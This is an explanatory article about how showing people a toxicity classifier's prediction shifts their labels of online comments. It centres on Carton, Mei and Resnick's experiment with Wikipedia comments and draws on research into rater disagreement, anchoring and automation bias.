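# How seeing a classifier's prediction changes people's toxicity labels

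## Toxicity labels and where people see a model's prediction

A toxicity label records someone's judgement of whether an online comment is rude, hateful or otherwise harmful. Websites use these labels to decide what to hide, and researchers use them to train classifiers, programs that predict how people would label unlabelled comments. People often already have a classifier's prediction on the screen when they label a comment. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, found that people who could see an unreliable classifier's prediction agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and labelled no more accurately. Whether this is a problem depends on what the label is for and what would make it correct.

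Many of the labels in research datasets come from crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for small payments, usually without training in the subject. Moderators work for a platform or a contractor, or volunteer, and they label comments by leaving them up or taking them down under the house rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. Dataset builders may rate few comments themselves, but they choose the comments, word the question and decide how to combine several people's answers into one label.

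### From ten ratings to a score of 0.3

The comments in Carton and colleagues' experiment come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowdworkers to judge whether such comments contained a personal attack. Every rater first had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten people judged each comment. Only about 1% of a random sample contained attacks, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. About 17% of those contained attacks. A companion dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, holds over 100,000 talk-page comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity instead, on a five-point scale.

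Take an invented comment: "Did you read the article before you rewrote it? Just wondering." Ten readers might rate it like this.

| Rating | Readers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic | 1 | 1 |
| Toxic | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Healthy | 2 | 0 |
| Very healthy | 1 | 0 |

The dataset builder converts each reader's answer to 1 if it is "toxic" or "very toxic" and to 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the comment's consensus toxicity, the share of a group of readers who call it toxic. If three of ten readers do, the consensus toxicity is 0.3.

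Collapsing the scale this way loses information. On the full scale, these ten readers' toxic and healthy ratings cancel out exactly. A comment that three readers found very toxic and seven found very healthy would also score 0.3, though it would be far more divisive. The score is also imprecise because it comes from only ten readers. Another ten could easily have produced a score of 0.1 or 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider pool of readers who would find the comment toxic runs from about 7% to 65%.

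Even so, the share keeps more information than a majority vote would. A majority vote would label this comment "not toxic", the same as a comment that nobody found toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues argued that a personal attack may have "no single true class", and they trained some models on shares and others on majority votes. For every type of model they tried, training on shares gave better predictions, even when the models were predicting the majority vote.

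### Why the answer depends on the readers

The best evidence that much of the disagreement about toxicity is something other than measurement error comes from a survey by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). They asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each, from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The researchers had oversampled comments that were likely to split opinion, so raters would be unanimous more often on comments from an ordinary feed.

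More importantly, the ratings varied with who was rating, in ways that random inattention would not explain. Holding other traits constant, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identify as LGBTQ+ as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who call religion very important as for those who call it unimportant. Having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having only witnessed it multiplied them by 0.78. Men and women did not differ significantly.

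Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement, though. Kumar and colleagues looked for the classifier score above which hiding comments would best match what each participant wanted to see. Compared with a single cut-off for everyone, setting a separate one for each demographic group improved accuracy by at most about 21%, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%. Some of that gain probably comes from fitting noise, since each person's cut-off was tuned on only twenty ratings, but the gap is wide. Two people of the same age, faith and politics can still read the invented comment differently, and no further fact about its text would show that one of them is wrong.

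### Three questions behind one label

The question "Is this toxic to me?" asks for a personal reaction, and the person answering is the only authority on it. "What will most people say?" asks for a prediction, which a poll of readers can check. "Does this break the rule?" asks for an interpretation of the site's rules, which a supervisor or an appeal can overturn. Someone who winced at the invented comment could truthfully answer yes to the first question, predict for the second that only a minority will object, and answer no to the third if the site forbids insults but allows sarcasm.

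Röttger and colleagues tested how much the question affects labels of hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity because it targets people for traits such as religion or race. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its members agreed with each other 74% of the time on average. The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and agreed 94% of the time. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The change in wording therefore didn't raise agreement by itself. People agreed more when they had detailed guidelines, and they were agreeing on what the guidelines counted as hate speech.

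In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), some people judged whether an item broke a rule, while others judged only whether it had the features the rule forbids. The first group found violations less often than the second found forbidden features, even though, logically, any item with those features breaks the rule. The gap averaged between 15 and 20 percentage points for photographs of meals and under 8 for forum comments. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a significant difference, so the effect for text is real but modest.

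A classifier trained on thousands of readers' ratings summarizes how those readers judged comments, so anyone forecasting what most people will say has good reason to give its prediction some weight. The prediction is weaker evidence about whether a comment breaks a site's rules, and hardly any evidence about one's own reaction. Carton and colleagues asked participants to forecast other people's judgements because the answers could be checked against an outside standard. They acknowledged that this task differs from moderation, where trained people apply community standards, usually after someone has reported a comment. Their participants also saw comments without the surrounding conversation, which can affect judgements. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that raters judged a higher share of comments toxic when they had the context.

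### What a classifier outputs, and how it errs

A toxicity classifier typically gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1. The meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the model. If the labels were the share of raters who objected to each comment, as Wulczyn and colleagues explain, a score of 0.3 is a prediction that 30% of raters would object. If the labels were majority votes, 0.3 is the estimated chance that most raters would object. The site's operator then picks a threshold and treats every comment that scores above it as toxic. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

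Products differ widely in how they trade off wrongly flagging harmless comments against missing toxic ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 on datasets that were half toxic and half not. On one set of mostly explicit comments, Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones. Google's own Natural Language API wrongly flagged 58% and missed under 2%. On a set of veiled, largely machine-written hate speech, Perspective missed 75%.

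Toxic comments are rare on real sites, so a test set that is half toxic makes a classifier's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and runs a classifier with the error rates Perspective had on the explicit comments. The classifier flags about 79 of the toxic comments and about 327 of the harmless ones. Four out of five flags are wrong, even though it classifies nearly 97% of all comments correctly.

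The errors also follow patterns. Kumar and colleagues examined the comments on which Perspective and their participants differed most. When Perspective scored a comment too high, the usual cause was friendly swearing. For example, it gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" 0.83, but no rater found the comment at all toxic. Of the comments it scored too low, the largest group (39%) attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Even when Perspective gave a comment 0.9 or more, participants judged it "not toxic" about half the time.

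Perspective has been the standard instrument in this field since 2017. Jigsaw will shut it down after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and catalogued its weaknesses. One is that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Rescoring one well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number counted as toxic by 49%. Researchers will need a saved copy of the scores to repeat an old experiment with the predictions its participants saw.

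Among the replacements, Detoxify is an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable language models that check text against a policy the user writes into the prompt. A person shown their output therefore sees a guess about whether a comment breaks a particular written rule, which may not track the share of readers who would object.

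Language models can also do the labelling themselves. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three models label texts from four datasets, including a sample of the Wikipedia toxicity comments. The raters' demographics made little difference to whether a model's label matched a given person's. Disagreement among the human raters made the most difference, and the more they disagreed, the less often the model matched any one of them. This is partly arithmetic, because a yes-or-no label on the 0.3 comment can match at most seven of the ten readers.

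### Where people see the output

Moderators see predictions mainly through review queues. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) shows why platforms would want to build these queues. On a representative sample of tweets from one day in 2022, no threshold let Perspective or the open classifiers find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful. GPT-5.1, now an older language model, caught many of the hateful tweets but raised very many false alarms. The scores still ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. A platform can therefore show its moderators the highest-scoring posts first. Moderators can then infer the prediction from a post's place in the queue, even if no score appears on the screen.

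Other sites attach a flag or a score to individual comments, or send people only the comments that score close to the threshold. A site can also let the software delete comments without human review, though Hartmann and colleagues note in their audit of the commercial services that Jigsaw advises against this. Small sites have also been able to use this software. Discourse, a program for running web forums, has a plugin that checks posts with Perspective, though people replying on its support forum now point site owners towards general language models instead.

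Dataset builders use predictions for pre-annotation, in which a model proposes a label for every comment and people confirm or change it. This is faster than labeling from scratch, and it makes the prediction the default label.

### Agreement, accuracy and highlighting

Agreement is the share of a person's answers that match the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Accuracy is the share that match the correct answer, which in Carton and colleagues' experiment comes from the consensus toxicity of each comment. Highlighting explains a prediction by marking the words in the comment that most influenced the classifier.

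When people agree with a classifier more often, their labels can become more accurate, less accurate, or neither. Suppose someone labels 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, and seeing the predictions raises their agreement with the classifier from 60% to 70% because they switch ten answers to match it. With only two possible labels, each switch either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If the classifier was right about eight of those ten comments, accuracy rises by six percentage points. If it was right about five, accuracy stays the same, and if it was right about two, accuracy falls by six points.

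When a classifier is better at the task than the people using it, deferring to it improves their results. Carton and colleagues pointed out that the model outperformed the participants in some earlier experiments, so anything that made people trust it more would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it improved their own judgment.

The question "is this toxic to me?" has no correct answer, so people's answers can only be compared with an unassisted baseline, which is how people label the same comments without seeing a prediction or explanation. When answers move from that baseline towards the classifier's prediction, a dataset builder who wants raters' own reactions loses some of them, even if the classifier predicts the majority view perfectly.

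## The experiment that showed people an unreliable prediction

In August 2018, Carton and colleagues recruited 588 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers post small paid tasks. They asked 108 of them to rate Wikipedia comments for toxicity. The other 480 guessed how those ratings had come out, and some of them saw a classifier's prediction next to each comment. The groups worked on the same comments, so comparing people who saw a prediction with people who didn't shows the prediction's effect. Carton and colleagues published the results in May 2020.

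### Guessing what other readers said

Each guesser read 48 comments and estimated what share of readers had called each one toxic, choosing from four answers: a small minority (under 25%), a minority (25% to 50%), a majority (50% to 75%) or a large majority (over 75%). The researchers call these bands quartiles, though each covers a quarter of the scale, not necessarily a quarter of the comments.

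If 16 of 54 readers call a comment toxic, its consensus toxicity is about 0.3, and the correct answer is "a minority". If the classifier predicts "a small minority" and a participant gives the same answer, it counts as agreement with the classifier but as an error in measuring accuracy.

Carton and colleagues offered four answers instead of two to make the task harder, which left people more room to improve. On ordinary comments from the dataset, their classifier put 96% on the right side of the 50% line but only 86% in the right quartile. Someone guessing at random would pick the right quartile a quarter of the time. However, a guess that is one quartile off counts the same as a guess that is three off, so accuracy would not change if a prediction only moved people's wrong guesses closer to the right quartile.

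### The classifier behind the predictions

The predictions came from a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and carries a running summary forward. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) describes the model, which was originally built to find personal attacks. One network selects words from the comment, and a second predicts the score from those words alone. During training, a third network learns to predict the score from the leftover words, and the first network is penalized when the third succeeds. This pushes the first network to select everything offensive in a comment, whereas a simpler design might select only the worst phrase. The researchers also set the model's output to 0.05 for a comment with no selected words, so the model rates a comment as harmless unless it selects words that raise the score.

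Recurrent networks were a common choice for text in 2018, and larger language models have since replaced them. The model's age matters less here than it would in a test of classifiers, because the researchers deliberately chose comments it often got wrong. The participants' dated expectations of machines may matter more, because few of them could have used anything like today's chatbots. People who use one every day might defer to a machine's label either more or less readily.

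### Why the researchers wanted so many mistakes

Carton and colleagues drew 96 comments from the Wikipedia toxicity ratings and split them into two sets of 48. Each set had 12 comments from each quartile of the original toxicity ratings. The model had predicted the right quartile for six of those 12 and a wrong one for the other six. For the two middle quartiles, the six errors were split evenly among the three wrong quartiles. The model had rarely rated a very toxic comment as harmless, or the reverse, so each outer quartile had only one such error, along with three predictions that were off by two quartiles and two that were off by one. Overall, the model's errors were too high as often as they were too low.

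This unusual sample was meant to avoid a problem with earlier experiments, in which the model was often much better at the task than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy to 61.9%, and adding a note that the model was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%.

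People could have made those gains just by following the model. Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the model was only 50% accurate. These participants still followed it more often than people who had seen no accuracy figure, and they got more answers right. If they had taken the figure seriously, they would have ignored the model, because half of the reviews were fake and random guessing would have been just as accurate.

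The same difficulty arises in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), where people estimated the prices of New York apartments less accurately than the model advising them. The researchers dealt with this partly by adding two odd apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's prices were far too high, and checking whether people noticed. Carton and colleagues went much further by using a sample in which half of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

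*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in eight earlier experiments on explanations, including Lai and Tan's. In all eight, the model working alone did better than people working with it.

People improve on the model's accuracy only if they overturn its mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. Carton and colleagues argued that this is most likely to be seen when people and the model are about equally accurate, because each will then often be right where the other is wrong. In a pilot, unassisted people had picked the right quartile about half the time, so a model that was also right half the time seemed comparable.

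### New labels, and a worse model

The original ratings came from about ten people per comment, so they depended a lot on chance. Carton and colleagues made this problem worse by looking for comments on which the model disagreed with the raters. The model was wrong about some of these comments, but for others the raters happened to be unusual. The researchers therefore collected new ratings before anyone started guessing.

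The researchers had 54 people rate each set, using the same five-point question as the original survey. Each set included two attention checks, each a sentence within a comment telling the rater to give that comment a specific rating, opposite to the one it deserved. Raters earned $1.50, plus $0.50 for each check they passed, and the researchers excluded the three people who failed both. Using Mechanical Turk for both stages also made the guessing fairer, because participants were guessing the opinions of people on their own platform.

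The larger group makes the correct answers more reliable, though some remain doubtful. When 16 of 54 readers call a comment toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the wider population runs from about 18% to 44%. This is much narrower than the interval for three out of ten readers, but it still includes the 25% boundary between "a small minority" and "a minority". Even someone who knew public opinion perfectly would get some borderline comments wrong.

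The model was right on only 36 of the 96 comments (37.5%) by the new labels, compared with 48 by the original ones. Some decline was likely, because luck in the original ratings had also produced some of the model's apparent successes. By the original labels, 24 predictions were too high and 24 too low, but by the new labels, 22 were too high and 38 too low. The Mechanical Turk readers had apparently found the comments more toxic than the original raters had.

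The participants and the model were also no longer evenly matched, because unassisted participants were right 54.4% of the time, 17 percentage points more often than the model. Carton and colleagues had intended to keep blind obedience to the model from looking like good judgment, as it would have in Lai and Tan's experiment, and they succeeded. But in their experiment it would look like bad judgment instead, so a small drop in accuracy would be little evidence of whether predictions from a better model do harm.

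### What participants saw and what they earned

The 480 guessers were split into six groups of 80, and 40 people in each group read each set of comments. One group saw only the comments, as a baseline, and another also saw the model's predictions. The other four groups saw the comments with certain words highlighted, and three of these groups also saw the predictions. Each person belonged to only one group, so the experiment measures how the average answer differs between groups, not whether an individual changed an answer.

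Participants saw the model's prediction to the right of the comment from the start, before they gave their own answer. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the model was "not entirely reliable" and that they would have to decide how much to rely on it. To distinguish the two answers, the researchers called the model's a "prediction" and the participant's "your guess".

The instructions described the model as "not entirely reliable" but did not give its error rate. Most people would probably take that to mean the model was usually right, when in fact it was wrong more often than right. Some of the participants' deference was therefore a reasonable response to the instructions, and the experiment cannot separate this from deference that would remain after an accurate warning.

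Giving the model's accuracy as a percentage might not have warned people enough. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, people followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. That effect disappeared only when people were also told that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times".

Participants in the toxicity experiment earned $1.25 plus $0.05 for each correct answer, up to a total of $3.65. The unassisted group averaged about 26 correct answers on the 48 comments, for a bonus of about $1.30. Someone who copied every prediction would have got 18 right on average, for a bonus of $0.90. Copying therefore cost only 40 cents and could save several minutes. The researchers left attention checks out of the guessing stage because checks would have pushed people to read every word, which could have hidden any time that highlighting saved.

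### Agreement rose and accuracy did not

Carton and colleagues used five measures to compare the two groups that saw no highlighting. Because the four possible answers were ordered, every wrong guess was either too low or too high. The researchers call the low guesses false negatives and the high ones false positives, and count both as shares of all answers, so the two rates and accuracy add up to 100%.

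| Measure | No prediction | Prediction visible | Model alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 43.2% | 53.5% | 100% | under 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 54.4% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 0.513 |
| Guess too low | 27.6% | 31.5% | 39.6% | 0.154 |
| Guess too high | 17.9% | 16.0% | 22.9% | 0.389 |
| Seconds per comment | 10.16 | 11.87 | – | 0.045 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prediction had no effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they ran 25 tests in all, and that many tests will usually produce a few differences by chance.

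Seeing the prediction clearly increased agreement with it. People who could not see it still matched it 43.2% of the time, because their own labels for the same comments were often the same as the model's. Showing the prediction raised agreement by 10.3 percentage points, or about five of the 48 comments. Only the 56.8% of answers that differed from the prediction when it was hidden had room to change, so the switch rate, the share of those answers that changed to match it, was about 18%.

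The groups with highlighting support this result. People who saw highlighted words but no prediction agreed with the classifier 43.6% of the time, compared with 51.9% to 53.3% in the three groups that saw both. Every group that saw the prediction agreed with it more often than either group that didn't, and by a similar margin.

Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, or about one comment in 48, which could easily be chance. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. If scores varied as much as they had in the pilot, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of five points to a gain of one or two, so it does not show that the prediction had no effect.

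Among people who saw the model's full highlighting, accuracy was one point higher with the prediction (52.4%) than without it (51.4%). Averaging the two comparisons gives a loss of about half a point, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the prediction probably made little difference to overall accuracy on these comments. Carton and colleagues describe its effect as marginally negative, but that gives too much weight to the first comparison, since the second showed a gain.

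The predictions affected people's labels even though average accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose on the comments where the model was right and fell on those where it was wrong, and the losses cancelled the gains. The model was wrong on 60 of the 96 comments, so for overall accuracy to fall by 1.9 points, accuracy on those 60 must have fallen by at least 3 points.

### Did everyone shift a little, or did a few people copy?

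Two different behaviours could produce a switch rate of 18%. All 80 people might have adopted the model's label on about one in five of the comments where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, or about 15 people might have copied every prediction while the other 65 ignored them. The first would suggest that the predictions influenced people's judgment, whereas the second would mostly reflect people hurrying through paid work.

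The quality of the workforce makes this a practical concern. In *The micro-task market for lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the same month, August 2018, and judged about 25% of the responses untrustworthy. Some respondents had disguised their location or apparently answered more than once, and others gave joking or careless answers. Carton and colleagues' participants were probably more reliable, because they had to be in the United States, with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. Ahler and colleagues set no minimum number of tasks in 2018, and in later surveys they found markedly better responses from workers who had completed more than 1,000.

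People who click at random would make the effect look smaller, because their answers match the model's prediction equally often whether or not they can see it. In a 2020 experiment by Ahler and colleagues, low-quality responses shrank the measured effect by 28%. Careless people who copy the prediction would instead make the effect look larger, because copying directly raises agreement with the model.

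As a check, Carton and colleagues removed the 22 of their 480 participants whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations below their group's average. The results barely changed. This rules out random clicking as the explanation, but someone who copied every prediction would have scored about 37.5%, which may not have been low enough for removal.

The timing is better evidence against mass copying. A few participants may well have copied, but copying is quick, so the group that saw the prediction should have been faster if copying had caused most of the effect. Instead, they took 11.87 seconds per comment, 17% longer than people who did not see it, or about 80 extra seconds over 48 comments. Carton and colleagues suggest that people needed the time to reconcile the prediction with their own opinion, though part of it could have been spent just reading the prediction. The time difference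 is fragile, because its p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.067 when the researchers removed the 22 low scorers.

### How far the result carries

The statistical tests treat the participants as a sample of people, so the small p-value for agreement means that another 80 Mechanical Turk workers would probably shift in the same direction. It is weaker evidence that people would shift the same way on other comments. All 96 comments came from one website, and the model was right on only 36 of them. A few unusual comments among those 36 could noticeably change how much correct predictions seemed to help people.

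The mix of right and wrong predictions matters even more, because it largely determines how accuracy changes. Suppose that seeing a prediction raises people's accuracy by eight points on comments where the model is right and lowers it by eight where the model is wrong. These figures are invented, but they fit the published averages. If the model is right 37.5% of the time, overall accuracy falls by two points, about what Carton and colleagues found. If the model is right half the time, accuracy stays the same. If it is right 86% of the time, as theirs was on ordinary comments, accuracy rises by almost six points, even though people are no better at telling good predictions from bad.

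The finding that accuracy did not improve is therefore specific to this sample. Bansal and colleagues got a different result when people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people, and in every condition people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Unlike Carton and colleagues' participants, theirs could also see how confident the model was in each answer, so the similar accuracy of people and the model may not fully explain the improvement.

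The sample was also far more toxic than what a moderator would normally see. Half of the comments were ones that most of their original raters had found toxic, compared with about a tenth of the full dataset. Carton and colleagues think the high rates of toxicity and error probably made participants more sceptical of the model than they would have been with ordinary comments. If so, people might agree with an ordinary classifier more than this experiment suggests, and they would have fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes.

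The effect could be stronger or weaker for professional moderators. Their written rules and the conversation around a comment may give them a reason to overrule the classifier. They also review far more than 48 comments, so they could learn which kinds their classifier gets wrong, or stop checking its predictions.

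## Why people move toward a prediction they can see

In Carton and colleagues' experiment, seeing the prediction led people to match it in about 18% of the cases where their answer would otherwise have differed. The researchers recorded people's answers but not their reasons, and several processes could have produced these switches.

Suppose a participant reads the comment "Did you read the article before you rewrote it? Just wondering." Without a prediction, she would guess that a minority of readers called it toxic, but the screen shows the prediction "a majority", and she answers "a majority". She may have weighed the prediction against her own view and moved towards it. Or she may have seen it before she had a view, started from it and stayed close to it. She may have wanted to finish quickly. She may also have reasoned that a program trained on readers' ratings could help her guess how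 readers had rated the comment.

| Process | What the person does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing advice | Forms a view, then moves part of the way | People who know more move less |
| Anchoring | Starts from the value on the screen and adjusts too little | Even a meaningless number moves answers |
| Saving effort | Accepts the prediction to avoid work | Answers come faster, and people object less when objecting takes work |
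| Treating the prediction as evidence of what others think | Updates a guess about other readers | People move less if they learn the model is poor, or if the question is about their own reaction |

These reasons for moving toward a prediction can overlap. Someone who treats the prediction as evidence still has to decide how much weight to give it, and may do so carelessly when tired. The reasons call for different remedies, however. Telling people truthfully how accurate the classifier is would help those who use its prediction as evidence, but would do little for those in a hurry.

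### Weighing advice against one's own view

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people a question, show them somebody else's answer and let them answer again. They measure the influence of the advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone first guesses that 30% of readers will call a comment toxic, sees advice of 70% and settles on 42%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if her first guess already matched it.

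The toxicity experiment would not have recorded this person's shift, because 30% and 42% both fall in the band "a minority". Someone who started at 45% and gave the same advice the same weight would end at 52.5% and be counted as switching to "a majority". A switch rate of 18% therefore doesn't mean that people gave the prediction a weight of 0.18, and predictions may have moved people's opinions more often than they changed the recorded answers.

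Studies usually find that people give advice too little weight. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them another student's guess for each event, drawn at random from an earlier study, and let them revise their answers. The average weight of advice was 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so averaging the two guesses would have been sensible, but 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average. The weight also varied a lot between answers, and was 0.3 or less for 58% of them and 0.7 or more for 22%.

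Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own answer but can't see the adviser's. People who know more have more reasons to recall, which fits his finding that the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33. Similarly, a participant in the toxicity experiment knew why the comment struck her as mild but saw no reasons behind the words "a majority". If Yaniv is right, people should move most on the comments they find hardest to judge.

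Discounting advice doesn't protect people from bad advice, however, unless they discount the bad advice more. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each person's first answer by 15 to 75 years, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The 76 participants gave this harmful advice an average weight of about 0.28 and the helpful advice about 0.34, which suggests they could tell the two apart only slightly. Their average error fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years, whereas advice from real students had cut the average error by about a fifth.

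Badly wrong advice can also make people's answers much less accurate, even when they give it little weight. The better-informed participants gave a weight of 0.31 to advice about 18 years from their first answer and only 0.23 to advice about 72 years away. Although they were rightly warier of the distant advice, it moved their answers by about 17 years, while the nearby advice moved them by less than six.

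### Anchoring on the first value

Weighing advice requires having a view of one's own, but in anchoring, people start from the prediction on the screen. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes how people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little, so different starting points lead to different answers.

In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The 55-point gap between the starting numbers produced a 20-point gap between the median estimates, about 36% as large. This is a little more than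 the weight Yaniv's students gave to real advice, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchoring is a second reason people can distrust a prediction and still move towards it. Someone may not treat the number as evidence but still start her thinking from it.

People can also anchor on their own first estimate. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not far enough to reach the correct answer, 40,320. Similarly, a person who has already formed an opinion of a comment may stick too closely to that opinion rather than to the prediction. Participants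 in the toxicity experiment saw the comment and the prediction together, so they could have anchored on either their own opinion or the prediction. Carton and colleagues suggested that asking for an answer before showing the prediction might reduce the prediction's influence.

It is hard to show that AI predictions act as anchors, because following a useful prediction can be rational. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced the final answers almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and the researchers called this anchoring. But the experts did better with the AI, and Rosbach and colleagues note that giving about half the weight to independent, well-meant advice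 is generally rational. The wheel of fortune is convincing evidence of anchoring because its number had no bearing on the question. A classifier's prediction usually does have some bearing, so a shift towards it counts as anchoring only if it is larger than the information in the prediction can justify.

### Saving effort

Accepting a prediction takes almost no work compared with checking it. Researchers often discuss this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A moderator might remove a harmless comment because the classifier flagged it, or let an abusive one through because the classifier did not flag it.

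Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias as cases where an expert was right alone, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range from earlier medical studies. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. The researchers also set a time limit for half of the images. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but the experts relied on the AI more and their wrong answers were further from the truth.

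The term "automation bias" describes a result without specifying its cause, and anchoring or misplaced trust could lead to the same mistakes. To test whether effort is a cause, researchers have to change how much work it takes to disagree. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this using a task unrelated to toxicity, in which 2,784 crowdworkers each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had chosen them by hand and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

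Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions lasted. They offered half a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. They randomly assigned people to the eight combinations of these conditions and scored everyone on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

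People who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong figures (undercorrection) and rejected fewer of the correct ones (overcorrection). This is what we would expect if people were saving effort, because only those who disagreed had extra work to do. But overcorrection may also have dropped because people who had to supply a better number looked for one and discovered that the AI's figure was right.

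The effect on accuracy was small and uncertain. People who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. The extra work made people more likely to accept the figures they were shown. They missed more mistakes but raised fewer false alarms, and on this mix of correct and incorrect figures the two effects roughly cancelled out.

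Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. Participants who began with three wrong figures judged the rest much like those who began with three correct ones. They may have checked each figure separately, or arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change. The bonus may have made little difference because people were already trying hard, or because it was small and only one in ten participants could win it.

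People's ability to recognize errors mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the digits were wrong, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Someone may accept a wrong figure because she can't tell that it's wrong, rather than because she is deferring to the machine. People also spent about the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so they probably never suspected many of the errors.

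Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Beck and colleagues surveyed people's views on AI and automation a week before the task. People with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey, and researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between enthusiasts and sceptics may explain the result. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. Their readiness to reject figures helped in a test where four of the seven were wrong, but it might have made them less accurate if nearly all had been right.

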